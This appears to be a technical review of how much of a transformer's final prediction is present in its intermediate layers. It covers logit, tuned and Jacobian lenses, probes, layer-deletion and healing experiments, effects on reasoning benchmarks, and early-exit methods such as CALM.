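"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tested whether altering a layer's state changes the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction in similar ways. In Pythia 160M, it replaced the state's coordinates along the ten most important directions at each layer with those from a different text. The changes in the two predictions were similar, more so at later layers, and the similarity was somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

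These checks make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mostly on irrelevant patterns. But in each test the model's own prediction passed through all the remaining layers, and those layers may be necessary to turn the same directions into an answer.

Sometimes the late layers make the answer worse. Belrose and colleagues gave models example questions with wrong answers, then a new question. For most models and tasks, some intermediate layer answered more accurately than the final one. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance by the final layer. The late layers evidently followed the pattern in the misleading examples. Truncation with a tuned lens would help here, but only because the full model behaves undesirably on these prompts.

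### Linear probes

A linear probe is an older and more flexible tool. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate classifier to each layer of a trained image network. With the network's weights frozen, each probe learns to predict the label from that layer's state alone:

$$\mathrm{Probe}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_l h_l + c_l)$$

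The probe replaces the original readout with a new matrix $W_l$, trained on the correct labels instead of the network's own predictions. The label can also be something the network never outputs, such as a word's part of speech.

Alain and Bengio found that the classes became steadily easier to separate linearly at deeper layers. They explain this as an indirect effect of training, which requires linear separability only at the last layer, where the network's own classifier is.

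Despite the steady rise, deeper layers can't contain more information about the label than earlier ones, because each state is computed from the one before it. A powerful enough decoder could recover from the first layer's state anything about the image that can be recovered from the last layer's. The remaining layers of the network are one such decoder. The claim that early layers already contain the answer is therefore trivial unless we limit the decoder. We can limit it to a linear probe or, more strictly, to the network's original readout.

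Three different facts about an intermediate state are easy to confuse:

- A probe can decode some information from the state.
- The original readout can turn the state into the right prediction.
- The rest of the model uses the information.

The early layers can work as a model without the late ones only if the readout can make sensible predictions from the intermediate state. Probes show only that the state contains certain information. For example, a probe might find the part of speech of the current word in a state from which the readout predicts nonsense. The later layers might also ignore the part of speech. To establish that they use it, one has to change the state and see whether the output changes.

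Even if truncation works, the full model may not rely on the prediction that the truncated model makes. The readout might give the right token for an intermediate state while the later layers recompute that token by another route.

### Intermediate states as embeddings

Some uses of a model don't need the readout. A search engine, for instance, can represent each document by an embedding, here a single vector for the whole text, and compare vectors to find similar documents. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the output of every layer as an embedding on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classifying texts, grouping them and ranking them by relevance. They tested the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, some transformers adapted for embedding, and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention.

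In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. Skean and colleagues reported an average improvement of 2% to 16%, with the best layer often around the middle of the network. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had reported a gain of at least 2% in average accuracy in three architectures. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) likewise concludes from its survey of related work that information about meaning is not always strongest at the final layer.

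The 16% gain may be overstated. The final layer is compared with the best of many intermediate layers, so if the same tasks are used to choose the layer and to score it, chance will favour the intermediate layers. A user with a new task would also have to find the right layer. Still, the result holds across several types of model, and chance alone wouldn't easily explain a gain this large.

Skean and colleagues suggest that the final layer becomes too specialised in the training objective. To predict the next token, a state has to distinguish between continuations such as "a" and "the", which is of little use for judging what a document is about. They also measured how widely the states spread over different directions, using the entropy

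$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the states, as a share of the total. The entropy is low when a few directions dominate. In models that predict the next token, it dropped markedly in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as compression that discards noise and keeps useful features.

This is the best evidence that the first half of a language model can be a useful model on its own. Someone who wants embeddings can delete the second half, save about half of the computation, and possibly get better results. But the tasks compare the vectors or train a small model on top of them. None of them uses the original readout to predict the next token, so a model could do well on all 32 tasks at a layer where its logit lens gives nonsense.

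### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens finds the map that best predicts the final output. Gurnee and colleagues instead derive a map from the effect that a state has on later states, which they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose that we change one coordinate of $h_l$ at position $t$ by a tiny amount and let the rest of the network run. The final state at $t$ will change a little, and so will the final states at later positions $t'$, which can read from position $t$ through attention. The matrix of all these rates of change is a Jacobian. The J-lens averages it over positions and over a thousand texts:

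$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The J-lens gives high scores to words that the state tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. These words may not include the next token.

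Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the three lenses could find a concept that the model has to work out but never writes. In one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the state along the "spider" direction with the same amount of the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the new concept's answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

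The J-lens recovered hidden concepts best in all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens did worst. On a prompt with "Mars" as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens detects early what kind of word is needed and then gives the most likely word of that kind. If so, the tuned lens can give the right answer before the model has computed it, and the layer where it first does so is weak evidence of when the model could stop.

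For this prompt, the logit lens gave unrelated fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the depth, then "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The logit lens shows what the model would output if the later layers were removed, so Sonnet 4.5 cut in half would answer with such a fragment, and if cut a little higher it might answer "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues chose their example prompts to show how the lenses differ, so these failures may be more common in the examples than in ordinary text. In all the examples, the three lenses agreed on the model's next token only in the last few layers.

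An arithmetic prompt shows why some answers appear only in late layers. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top rank about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Experiments that altered the states confirmed this order. The late layers carried out the last step of the calculation, so a truncated model would lack that step.

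### Information the model contains but doesn't use

The J-lens experiments also show that information can be easy to read from the stream even when the task doesn't use it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". After the swap, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

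A lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. The model must have kept track of the length in both cases, but the length was in a form the lens could read only when the model was asked about it. Finding nothing with a lens is therefore only weak evidence that the information is missing.

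The ranking of the lenses reverses when they are used to predict the next token. The tuned lens, which is trained for this, was the best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. But on prompts that needed an intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for a hidden concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

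An informal attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2 reportedly failed. It used 60 prompts and checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium (355 million). This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found for next-token prediction. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is a more serious problem because that task is closer to its purpose.

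Neither test looked for unspoken intermediate concepts, where Gurnee and colleagues claim the J-lens has an advantage. The attempt fitted the lens on 30 texts, and later on 150, instead of 1,000. The small sample may not be the main problem, since Gurnee and colleagues found an advantage in Sonnet 4.5 with as few as ten texts. More importantly, GPT-2 is small and unusually well suited to the logit lens. The J-lens may not help with small models, but these tests don't show whether it works on large ones.

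The attempt did expose a problem with scoring lenses by rank. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ made the J-lens beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers. But its top predictions across all 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all generic ones such as commas. Common tokens are often right, so a lens can get a good average rank even if its output barely depends on the text. A truncated model could score well for the same reason, and checking whether its predictions vary sensibly with the input would reveal this.

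### From fixed text to writing

These lens scores are all measured on existing text, so at each position the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even if the lens would have predicted different ones. When a truncated model generates text by itself, each token it chooses becomes part of its input.

In nostalgebraist's example, a lens that predicts "oreceptor" after "an aut" makes one error. The model is then given the real continuation, "oregressive", so the lens can be right at the next position. A truncated GPT-2 generating the sentence itself would have to continue from "autoreceptor", a neuroscience term, and might well go on to write about neurons. The lens score doesn't measure how the model would handle this, because the test never includes that text.

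A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a truncated network makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token as long as everything before it is correct, and that after its first mistake it never recovers. On a fixed text of $T$ tokens, the expected number of mistakes is $\varepsilon T$. When the network writes $T$ tokens itself, the expected number of bad tokens is

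$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 300$, the first number is 3 and the second is about 206. Real models do better than this because they can sometimes recover after a mistake. How often a truncated model recovers depends on how well its remaining layers handle its own mistakes. A test on fixed text can't measure this because the model never has to continue from its own output.

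## How many layers can be deleted before a language model fails, and at what?

To make language models smaller and faster, researchers delete some layers and test what remains on practical tasks, including ones where the model writes the answer itself. Most keep the final layer, so their experiments are block deletions rather than truncations. The results depend heavily on the task. Some models from 2023 kept almost all of their multiple-choice accuracy after losing 40% of their layers, whereas a reasoning model from 2025 became much worse at competition mathematics after losing two of its 36 layers.

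### Choosing a block by angular distance

Gromov and colleagues looked for runs of layers that hardly change the direction of the stream. If we remove the $n$ layers after layer $l$, the next layer receives $h_l$ instead of $h_{l+n}$, so the damage should be small when the two states are similar. They measured the difference as an angle:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

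The distance is 0 if the states point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the number of layers $n$ to remove.
2. Run sample texts through the full model and average $d$ for every possible starting point $l$. Gromov and colleagues used 10,000 samples from C4, a dataset of web text, and measured only the last token of each, since no other position depends on the whole text.
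3. Find the $l$ with the smallest average distance, remove the $n$ layers after it, and feed $h_l$ straight into layer $l+n+1$.
4. If necessary, heal the model with a short finetuning run.

Gromov and colleagues healed their models with QLoRA, a form of finetuning that needs relatively little memory. It stores the existing weights at 4-bit precision, freezes them, and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $r$ is called the rank of the correction. They corrected only the MLPs, using rank 64 for four of their seven models and ranks between 2 and 8 for the others. They trained each model on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4. Llama 2 was originally trained on more than two trillion tokens, so healing added less than 0.02% to its training text.

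They chose the lower ranks because these gave better MMLU accuracy, so the healed MMLU scores may be slightly too high. In Mistral-7B, lowering the rank improved MMLU accuracy but worsened the loss on web text.

### Where multiple-choice accuracy collapses

As more layers went, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then suddenly fell to 25%, the level of guessing among four options. The point of collapse differed between model families:

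| Models | Number of layers | Share removed when MMLU accuracy falls to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | About 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | About 35% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | About 25% |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | About 20% |

BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, showed the same pattern. Healing only slightly changed the point at which performance on MMLU collapsed, but it made a larger difference on BoolQ. On Llama-2-7B, using distance to choose which block to remove worked better than removing random layers or the earliest ones.

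These models are now three years old, and the thresholds don't carry over to other models. Llama-2-7B could lose more than twice as many layers as Qwen 7B, though both have 32. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have had more training relative to their size, which would leave fewer redundant weights.

Without healing, the loss on web text jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Healing removed this jump. In the healed Llama-2-70B, the loss rose only slowly until at least 80% of the layers were gone, although MMLU accuracy had already fallen to chance when 40% to 50% were gone. A model can therefore predict web text tolerably well while answering MMLU questions no better than chance.

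Llama-2-70B's scores on two other tests fell as soon as any layers were removed. In GSM8K, the model writes out solutions to school mathematics problems, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible ending for a passage. But its accuracy on MMLU stayed flat at first, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues tentatively conclude that the early layers are important for storing knowledge and the late ones for reasoning.

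*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives some indirect support. It compared each layer's states when a model answered at once and when it reasoned first. The states were similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. Small differences could also grow with depth for other reasons, so deleting layers is the more direct test.

### Removing the deepest layers except the last

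The simple procedure of Gromov and colleagues is the experiment closest to truncation. It removes the deepest layers but keeps the last one. Removing 40 of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers this way leaves layers 1 to 39 and layer 80.

Without healing, accuracy on both question-answering tests fell quickly towards chance, and the loss rose steeply after only a few deletions. This is strong evidence against the truncation claim for Llama-2-70B, but layer 80 might have caused the failure. It receives $h_{39}$ instead of $h_{79}$, so it might spoil a state that the readout could have decoded directly. Gromov and colleagues didn't run the truncated model to check, but the logit-lens failures in other models make this unlikely.

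Removing the block chosen by distance leaves the same number of layers, but the block ends earlier, so the shortened model keeps more of the last layers. This model answers MMLU questions well even without healing. Most of the late layers are therefore unnecessary for MMLU, but the last few are needed unless further training makes up for their loss. The early layers don't work as a model on their own, or even with layer 80 attached.

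After healing, the simple method worked nearly as well as deleting the chosen block. Deleting the chosen block gave slightly higher accuracy before the collapse, the simple method perhaps collapsed slightly later, and their losses were almost the same. The model is unlikely to have learned the law, medicine and history that MMLU covers from the few hundred million tokens of web text used for healing, so the state at the cut must already have contained most of what the model needed to choose its answers.

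So the early layers had computed most of what MMLU requires, but in a form that the last layer and the readout couldn't use. The tuned lens supports a similar conclusion about next-token predictions. Healing is less precise than the tuned lens, though, because it adjusts the MLPs in every remaining layer and can change what the early layers compute. Training only the final layer would show whether the problem lies entirely at the cut.

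### Block influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately with a measure they call block influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{l-1}\cdot h_l}{\|h_{l-1}\|\,\|h_l\|}\right]$$

The average is over all tokens in a sample of books. The method deletes the lowest-scoring layers, which need not be adjacent, without further training.

For a single layer, block influence and angular distance measure nearly the same thing, since both depend on the cosine between the layer's input and output. For many layers they can disagree completely. In the earlier network of 18 layers that each rotate the state by 5 degrees, each layer has a block influence of $1-\cos 5° \approx 0.004$, so all of them look expendable. But the angular distance across all 18 is 0.5, so removing them together would change the state a great deal.

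Real layers also drift, though less. *FoldGPT* (2024) found a cosine similarity above 0.9 for most single middle layers. The similarity stayed above 0.8 across several consecutive layers in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B, but across only two in the smaller TinyLlama.

Block influence also depends on the sample text. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) computed it for Qwen3-8B. The lowest-scoring layers were mostly in the middle of the network with text from books, but with mathematics problems the three lowest were all among the first four layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking hardly changed.

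Men and colleagues removed about 27% of the parameters of Llama-2-7B this way. MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, and the model kept an average of 86% of its original performance over 13 tests. But it failed almost completely on XSum, the only test that required a written summary, where its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

Tests on which the original model scored no better than chance also inflate the average. On a Chinese test with three possible answers, Llama-2-7B scored 33.0% both before and after the deletion. On a test with two possible answers, it started at exactly 50%. The model had no measurable ability on these tests to lose, but they count as perfect retention.

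Summarisation collapsed in only some models, so no single failure point for written answers would fit them all. With about a quarter of the parameters removed, Llama-2-13B's score fell from 23.5 to 17.6, while Baichuan2-7B's fell from 20.8 to 0.04. The score of Mamba-2.8B, which isn't a transformer, fell only from 15.0 to 14.0.

### Truncation by one layer

Men and colleagues also deleted only the final layer of Llama-2-7B, which is truncation in the strict sense. This harmed the model's predictions more than deleting five layers with low block influence from elsewhere in a compressed version of the same model. Deleting the final layer raised perplexity on text from books from 7.60 to 13.37, an increase in loss of 0.56. Deleting the five layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 11.42, an increase in loss of 0.35. MMLU accuracy was unchanged at 43.2%.

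Nearly all the harm came from the final layer's MLP. Removing only that layer's attention gave a perplexity of 7.65, while removing only its MLP gave 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP works as part of the classifier that turns states into tokens.

One could then treat the final layer as part of the readout and remove only layers below it. The truncation claim is more reasonable under this definition, but it still doesn't hold for Llama-2-70B, because removing the deepest layers except the last failed without healing.

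Evidence on MMLU alone is more mixed. Men and colleagues also removed layers in order from the deepest, and their definition of this method does not exclude the final layer. MMLU accuracy held up well, although perplexity was worse than when they chose layers by block influence. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that Llama-2-13B could lose some late layers before its MMLU accuracy fell. It is unclear why Llama-2-70B was more sensitive. But if a model keeps its MMLU accuracy while its perplexity rises sharply, it still works nearly as well as the full model for answering multiple-choice questions, but not for predicting text.

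### Reasoning models from 2025

Recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues tested two such models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B finetuned on worked solutions. They removed either the layers with low block influence or the deepest layers except the last, or they merged neighbouring layers by combining their weights. The hardest test was AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

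With layers chosen by block influence, Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but its AIME24 accuracy was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Having more room to reason did little to compensate. The table gives AIME24 accuracy for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the three methods:

| Layers removed | With 512 tokens of reasoning | With 8,192 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 35% | 45% |
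| Two | 8% | 15% |

The smaller s1.1-7B was more fragile, and losing one layer was enough to impair it badly. When Wang and colleagues removed each layer in turn, almost every one mattered for AIME24. In the single-layer deletions on Pythia 6.9B, by contrast, only the first layer mattered much for the loss on ordinary text. A long calculation can depend on a layer that has almost no effect on the average token.

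The shortened models often got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, removing one layer with low block influence raised the share of looping answers from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. Finetuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops, but accuracy remained below that of the original models, and the gap widened as the models reasoned for longer.

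Finetuning also restored some visible reasoning habits. On AIME24, the finetuned versions of s1.1-7B checked and revised their work about as often as the original, but usually divided problems into fewer subgoals. Models that no longer loop can still reason badly, so looping is at most part of the explanation.

It isn't clear which late layers are safest to remove. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed two layers from each model and then lightly finetuned it. Qwen3-8B solved 57% of the AIME24 problems without the two layers just before the last, but only 20% without the two with the lowest block influence. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, s1.1-7B solved only 13% without the two layers just before the last, but 51% without the two with the lowest block influence. These scores are probably too high, because each is the best of five training settings, chosen on the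 test problems themselves, but the better pair to remove still clearly differed between the two models.

The cleanest comparison between multiple-choice tests and written answers comes from Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each shortened model on MMLU in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, only the first few layers mattered. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle or late layers also caused substantial drops in score. The questions and deletions were the same, so the scoring method must explain the difference.

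Song and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. Deleting a single layer lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases, and the final layer was among the most damaging to remove. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which are units that work in parallel, and removing just one head from the final layer lowered accuracy by about 60 points in some cases. In Llama-2-7B, removing all of the final layer's attention barely changed the perplexity. Removing the whole final layer harmed both models, but apparently for different reasons.

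### How much finetuning restores

Shrestha and colleagues investigated how much of the damage from deleting layers a researcher with a single large GPU can undo. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-following models from 2024 (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3), then finetuned what remained with QLoRA. Removing the layers made the Llama and Qwen models about 1.3 times faster.

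The training prompts came from a public dataset, but the original model wrote new answers to replace the dataset's own. The shortened model then learned to imitate the original. This worked much better than using the dataset's answers. With Llama, the average performance retained on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 26 percentage points with prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. The average on four tests of written answers rose by 31 percentage points with prompts from Dolci, another instruction dataset.

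The table shows the share of the original model's performance that remains after removing the layers with the lowest block influence and training on Dolci prompts. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test the ability to write short programs.

| Model | Multiple choice (average) | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |
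| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% |

Multiple-choice performance recovered well in every model, but mathematics and programming recovered much less. Mistral recovered 71.5% of its original score on MBPP+, but the original model solved only about 13% of those problems and the shortened one 9%. Summarisation recovered well in three models but collapsed in Mistral, so tasks that require written answers don't all depend on depth in the same way.

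Shrestha and colleagues also removed layers from the end of the network. They don't mention keeping the final layer, so this was truncation followed by finetuning, or something very close to it. Finetuning largely made up for the loss of Qwen2.5's last two layers, and the model kept 95% of its GSM8K performance and 93% of its summarisation score. Without its last seven layers, a quarter of the network, the finetuned model kept only 15% and 60%.

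After losing two layers from the end, Llama kept 87% of its GSM8K performance but only 4% of its summarisation score. One possible reason is that it failed to end its responses when they were complete. Removing one late layer from Mistral made it add rambling text after a valid response. Extra text may not affect a mathematics score if the answer contains the right number, but it would sharply lower a score that compares a whole summary with a reference.

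Shrestha and colleagues tested whether better training would close the gap by finetuning all the weights of three shortened models on GSM8K training problems, with eight solutions per problem written by the original model. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the original. Llama's rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3%, and Mistral's reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

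The paper describes this as a favourable setting for recovery, but two of the models did better with QLoRA and the general Dolci prompts, which had already brought Llama to 60.1% on GSM8K and Mistral to 18.2%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, later raised Mistral to 28.5%, although its accuracy dropped sharply when training went on too long. None of these methods restored the original performance, but recovery depends so much on the training that the best figures so far are not upper limits.

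A much larger training run also fell short. Nvidia removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, then trained it to imitate the larger model on about 94 billion tokens, nearly 300 times the most that Gromov and colleagues used for healing. Shrestha and colleagues finetuned it further on Dolci prompts and measured 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which they put at 49% and 34% of the original performance. Nvidia reported better results after several more stages of training on mathematics, code and human preferences. Recovery may still be possible, but the Minitron result suggests that it takes more than a large amount of general training.

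### Arithmetic and brackets

Long answers can fail for many reasons, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested arithmetic problems whose answer is a single token, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They used 200 problems with single-digit answers and checked which digit the model ranked first. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama could greatly reduce accuracy, and the layers that mattered most were roughly the same ones whose removal harmed GSM8K performance.

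Accuracy averaged 29% across three models after a quarter of their layers were deleted. Finetuning restored only part of the lost accuracy. Llama recovered best, reaching about 50%, compared with 60% for the original model. Minitron's accuracy fell from 58% to 13% after the deletion, hardly better than guessing among ten digits, and training on 94 billion tokens did not restore it.

The answer is a single token, so these failures can't come from errors accumulating over a long answer. The shortened models seem unable to do part of the calculation itself. In one GSM8K solution, a shortened model set up the problem correctly but then calculated 32 times 6 as 364.

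Writing code is a similar test because a program with a mismatched bracket won't run. To close brackets correctly, a model has to keep track of which ones are open and in what order. Removing one particular layer from Qwen2.5 sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced brackets. One shortened model closed a square bracket with a round one. Such errors persisted after finetuning, as did references to undefined variables.

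In Qwen2.5 and Llama, the text remained mostly coherent after the deletions that harmed mathematics and programming the most, so a general loss of fluency doesn't explain the harm. In Mistral, deleting one particular layer sharply increased repetition but did not lower performance on the tasks.

### Why multiple-choice scores can survive

A multiple-choice test compares only a few tokens. If $V$ is the vocabulary and $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, the two kinds of test select

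$$\underset{v \in \{A,B,C,D\}}{\arg\max}\ p(v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underset{v \in V}{\arg\max}\ p(v)$$

respectively, if the generating model always writes its top token. Suppose that the full model gives "B" a score of 9, "A" a score of 7 and a comma a score of 4. After some layers are gone, the scores are 5, 4 and 6. The model still gets the multiple-choice question right, because "B" beats "A". When it writes the answer itself, it writes a comma. Deletion can lower the scores of all four options, or raise those of irrelevant tokens, without any effect on the multiple-choice result.

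This explains how the same deletion could appear harmless under one of Song and colleagues' scoring methods and harmful under another. Wen and colleagues saw the same effect after removing individual weights.

The test also requires only one decision. A solution to a competition problem may need thousands of tokens, and one wrong intermediate result can make the rest useless. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the shortened models failed even arithmetic problems that needed only one token. Llama-2-70B also kept its MMLU accuracy after losing many layers when it wrote out its reasoning first. This is weaker evidence, because the full model scored only about 43% with written reasoning and 69% without it. The reasoning may have contributed little, in which case damaging it would barely affect accuracy.

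How many layers can be deleted also depends on the kind of question. Many MMLU questions ask for a fact, and the healing results suggest that the middle of the network already contains enough information to recognise the right option. Arithmetic requires combining several inputs in order, and in the J-lens experiments each intermediate result appeared deeper in the network than the one before. A network with fewer layers has fewer steps for such a calculation before it must produce a token.

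HellaSwag seems to be an exception among multiple-choice tests, because its score declined immediately in Llama-2-70B. Gromov and colleagues classify it as a reasoning task, but the scoring method could also explain the decline. The standard version adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate ending instead of asking for a letter, so a small error in each token can change which ending wins. This makes HellaSwag closer than MMLU to a measurement of loss, which also worsened with every deletion. Song and colleagues found that removing any one middle or late layer of Llama 3.1 8B had a negligible effect on HellaSwag, so the errors may become large enough to change the results only when several layers are missing.

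None of this fully explains why MMLU accuracy collapses so suddenly. If deletion only narrowed the gap between the right option and the others, the model should fail first on questions with small gaps, and accuracy should decline gradually. A sudden collapse suggests that all the questions depend on a shared step, perhaps matching the chosen answer to its letter, and that the model loses this step at a particular depth. Web text probably seldom requires this step, so healing on it would do little to restore the step, and the loss would not jump at the same point.

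## Can a model stop at an early layer on easy inputs?

Early exit skips a model's late layers only on easy tokens, instead of deleting them for every token. The amount of computation saved depends on how many tokens are easy.

### How early exit works

A model with early exit generates each token in four steps:

1. Run the layers up to an exit point, layer $l$.
2. Apply an exit readout to $h_l$ to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This can be the original readout, the original with a trained map in front of it (as in the tuned lens), or a new output matrix.
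3. Compute a confidence score $c_l$, such as the probability of the top token.
4. If $c_l$ is at least some threshold $\lambda$, output the top token and skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, continue to the next exit point or the final layer.

A lower threshold saves more computation but causes more mistakes. The confidence test also takes computation, because the exit readout must score the whole vocabulary. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) estimates that in a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, this takes about as much computation as five layers. Testing after every layer could easily use more computation than it saves.

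Attention causes a harder problem. To process a new token, attention in layer 20 needs a key and a value for each earlier token, which layer 20 computes from that token's stream and stores. If an earlier token exited after layer 10, layer 20 has no key or value for it, a problem that *River-LLM* (2026) calls KV Cache Absence. The usual solution is to reuse $h_{10}$ as the token's state in every layer it skipped and compute each layer's key and value from it. This takes much less computation than running the layers. In the residual equation, this is equivalent to setting the skipped writes to zero for that token, so later tokens attend to keys and values that lack the skipped layers' contributions.

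### CALM

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, built an early-exit system called CALM. They used a small T5, a transformer in which one stack of layers reads the input and another, the decoder, writes the output. The decoder had eight layers, and they trained it to predict from all of them. If $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ is again the loss from applying the readout to $h_l$, the training loss was

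$$\sum_{l=1}^{8}\omega_l\,\mathcal{L}(h_l), \qquad \omega_l = \frac{l}{1+2+\dots+8}$$

The last layer gets 22% of the weight and the first gets 3%.

The first test used an ideal exit rule, or oracle, that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the full model's. On news summaries, it used an average of 1.53 layers per token. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model. The oracle always picks the full model's token, so only the states reused in the skipped layers could have caused the difference. When the skipped layers reused the exit layer's keys and values instead of computing their own, the score fell to 23.02.

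A real exit rule can't check the full model's answer. Schuster and colleagues tried three confidence scores:

- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the cosine similarity between the states before and after the latest layer
- the output of a small classifier that predicts whether the top token will match the full model's

The gap generally allowed the earliest exits. CALM uses sample prompts to choose a threshold that keeps the average difference between its outputs and the full model's within a set limit, with 95% confidence. The difference is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. On summaries, CALM used 5.73 layers per token with a limit of 0.1 and 2.62 with a limit of 0.25. At the 0.25 limit, it ran 2.6 times faster than the full model. In both cases, scoring the vocabulary so often more than doubled the total arithmetic, but the hardware could do the scoring in parallel with the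 next layer.

Schuster and colleagues also found that a wrong token does more damage near the start of an output, because more of the text depends on it. CALM can therefore start with a higher confidence threshold and lower it as the output gets longer.

### Overthinking

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, say that a network overthinks when it reaches the right answer at an intermediate layer but keeps computing. They attached six small classifiers to each of several image networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the total computation. By their count, 95% of CIFAR-10 images didn't need the full network. For Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the figure was 69%.

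The extra computation turned a right answer into a wrong one for 4% of CIFAR-10 images and 14% of Tiny ImageNet images. But these figures count an image if any of the six classifiers gets it right, so some of the right answers will be lucky guesses. A real exit rule also has to choose a classifier without access to the correct answer.

The late layers more clearly caused the errors in a VGG-16 that Kaya and colleagues had deliberately corrupted. They trained it to label any image with a small white square in one corner as a dog. The final classifier got only 12% of such images right, but the fourth internal classifier got 87% right. Exiting when an internal classifier was confident enough raised the network's accuracy from 12% to 84%.

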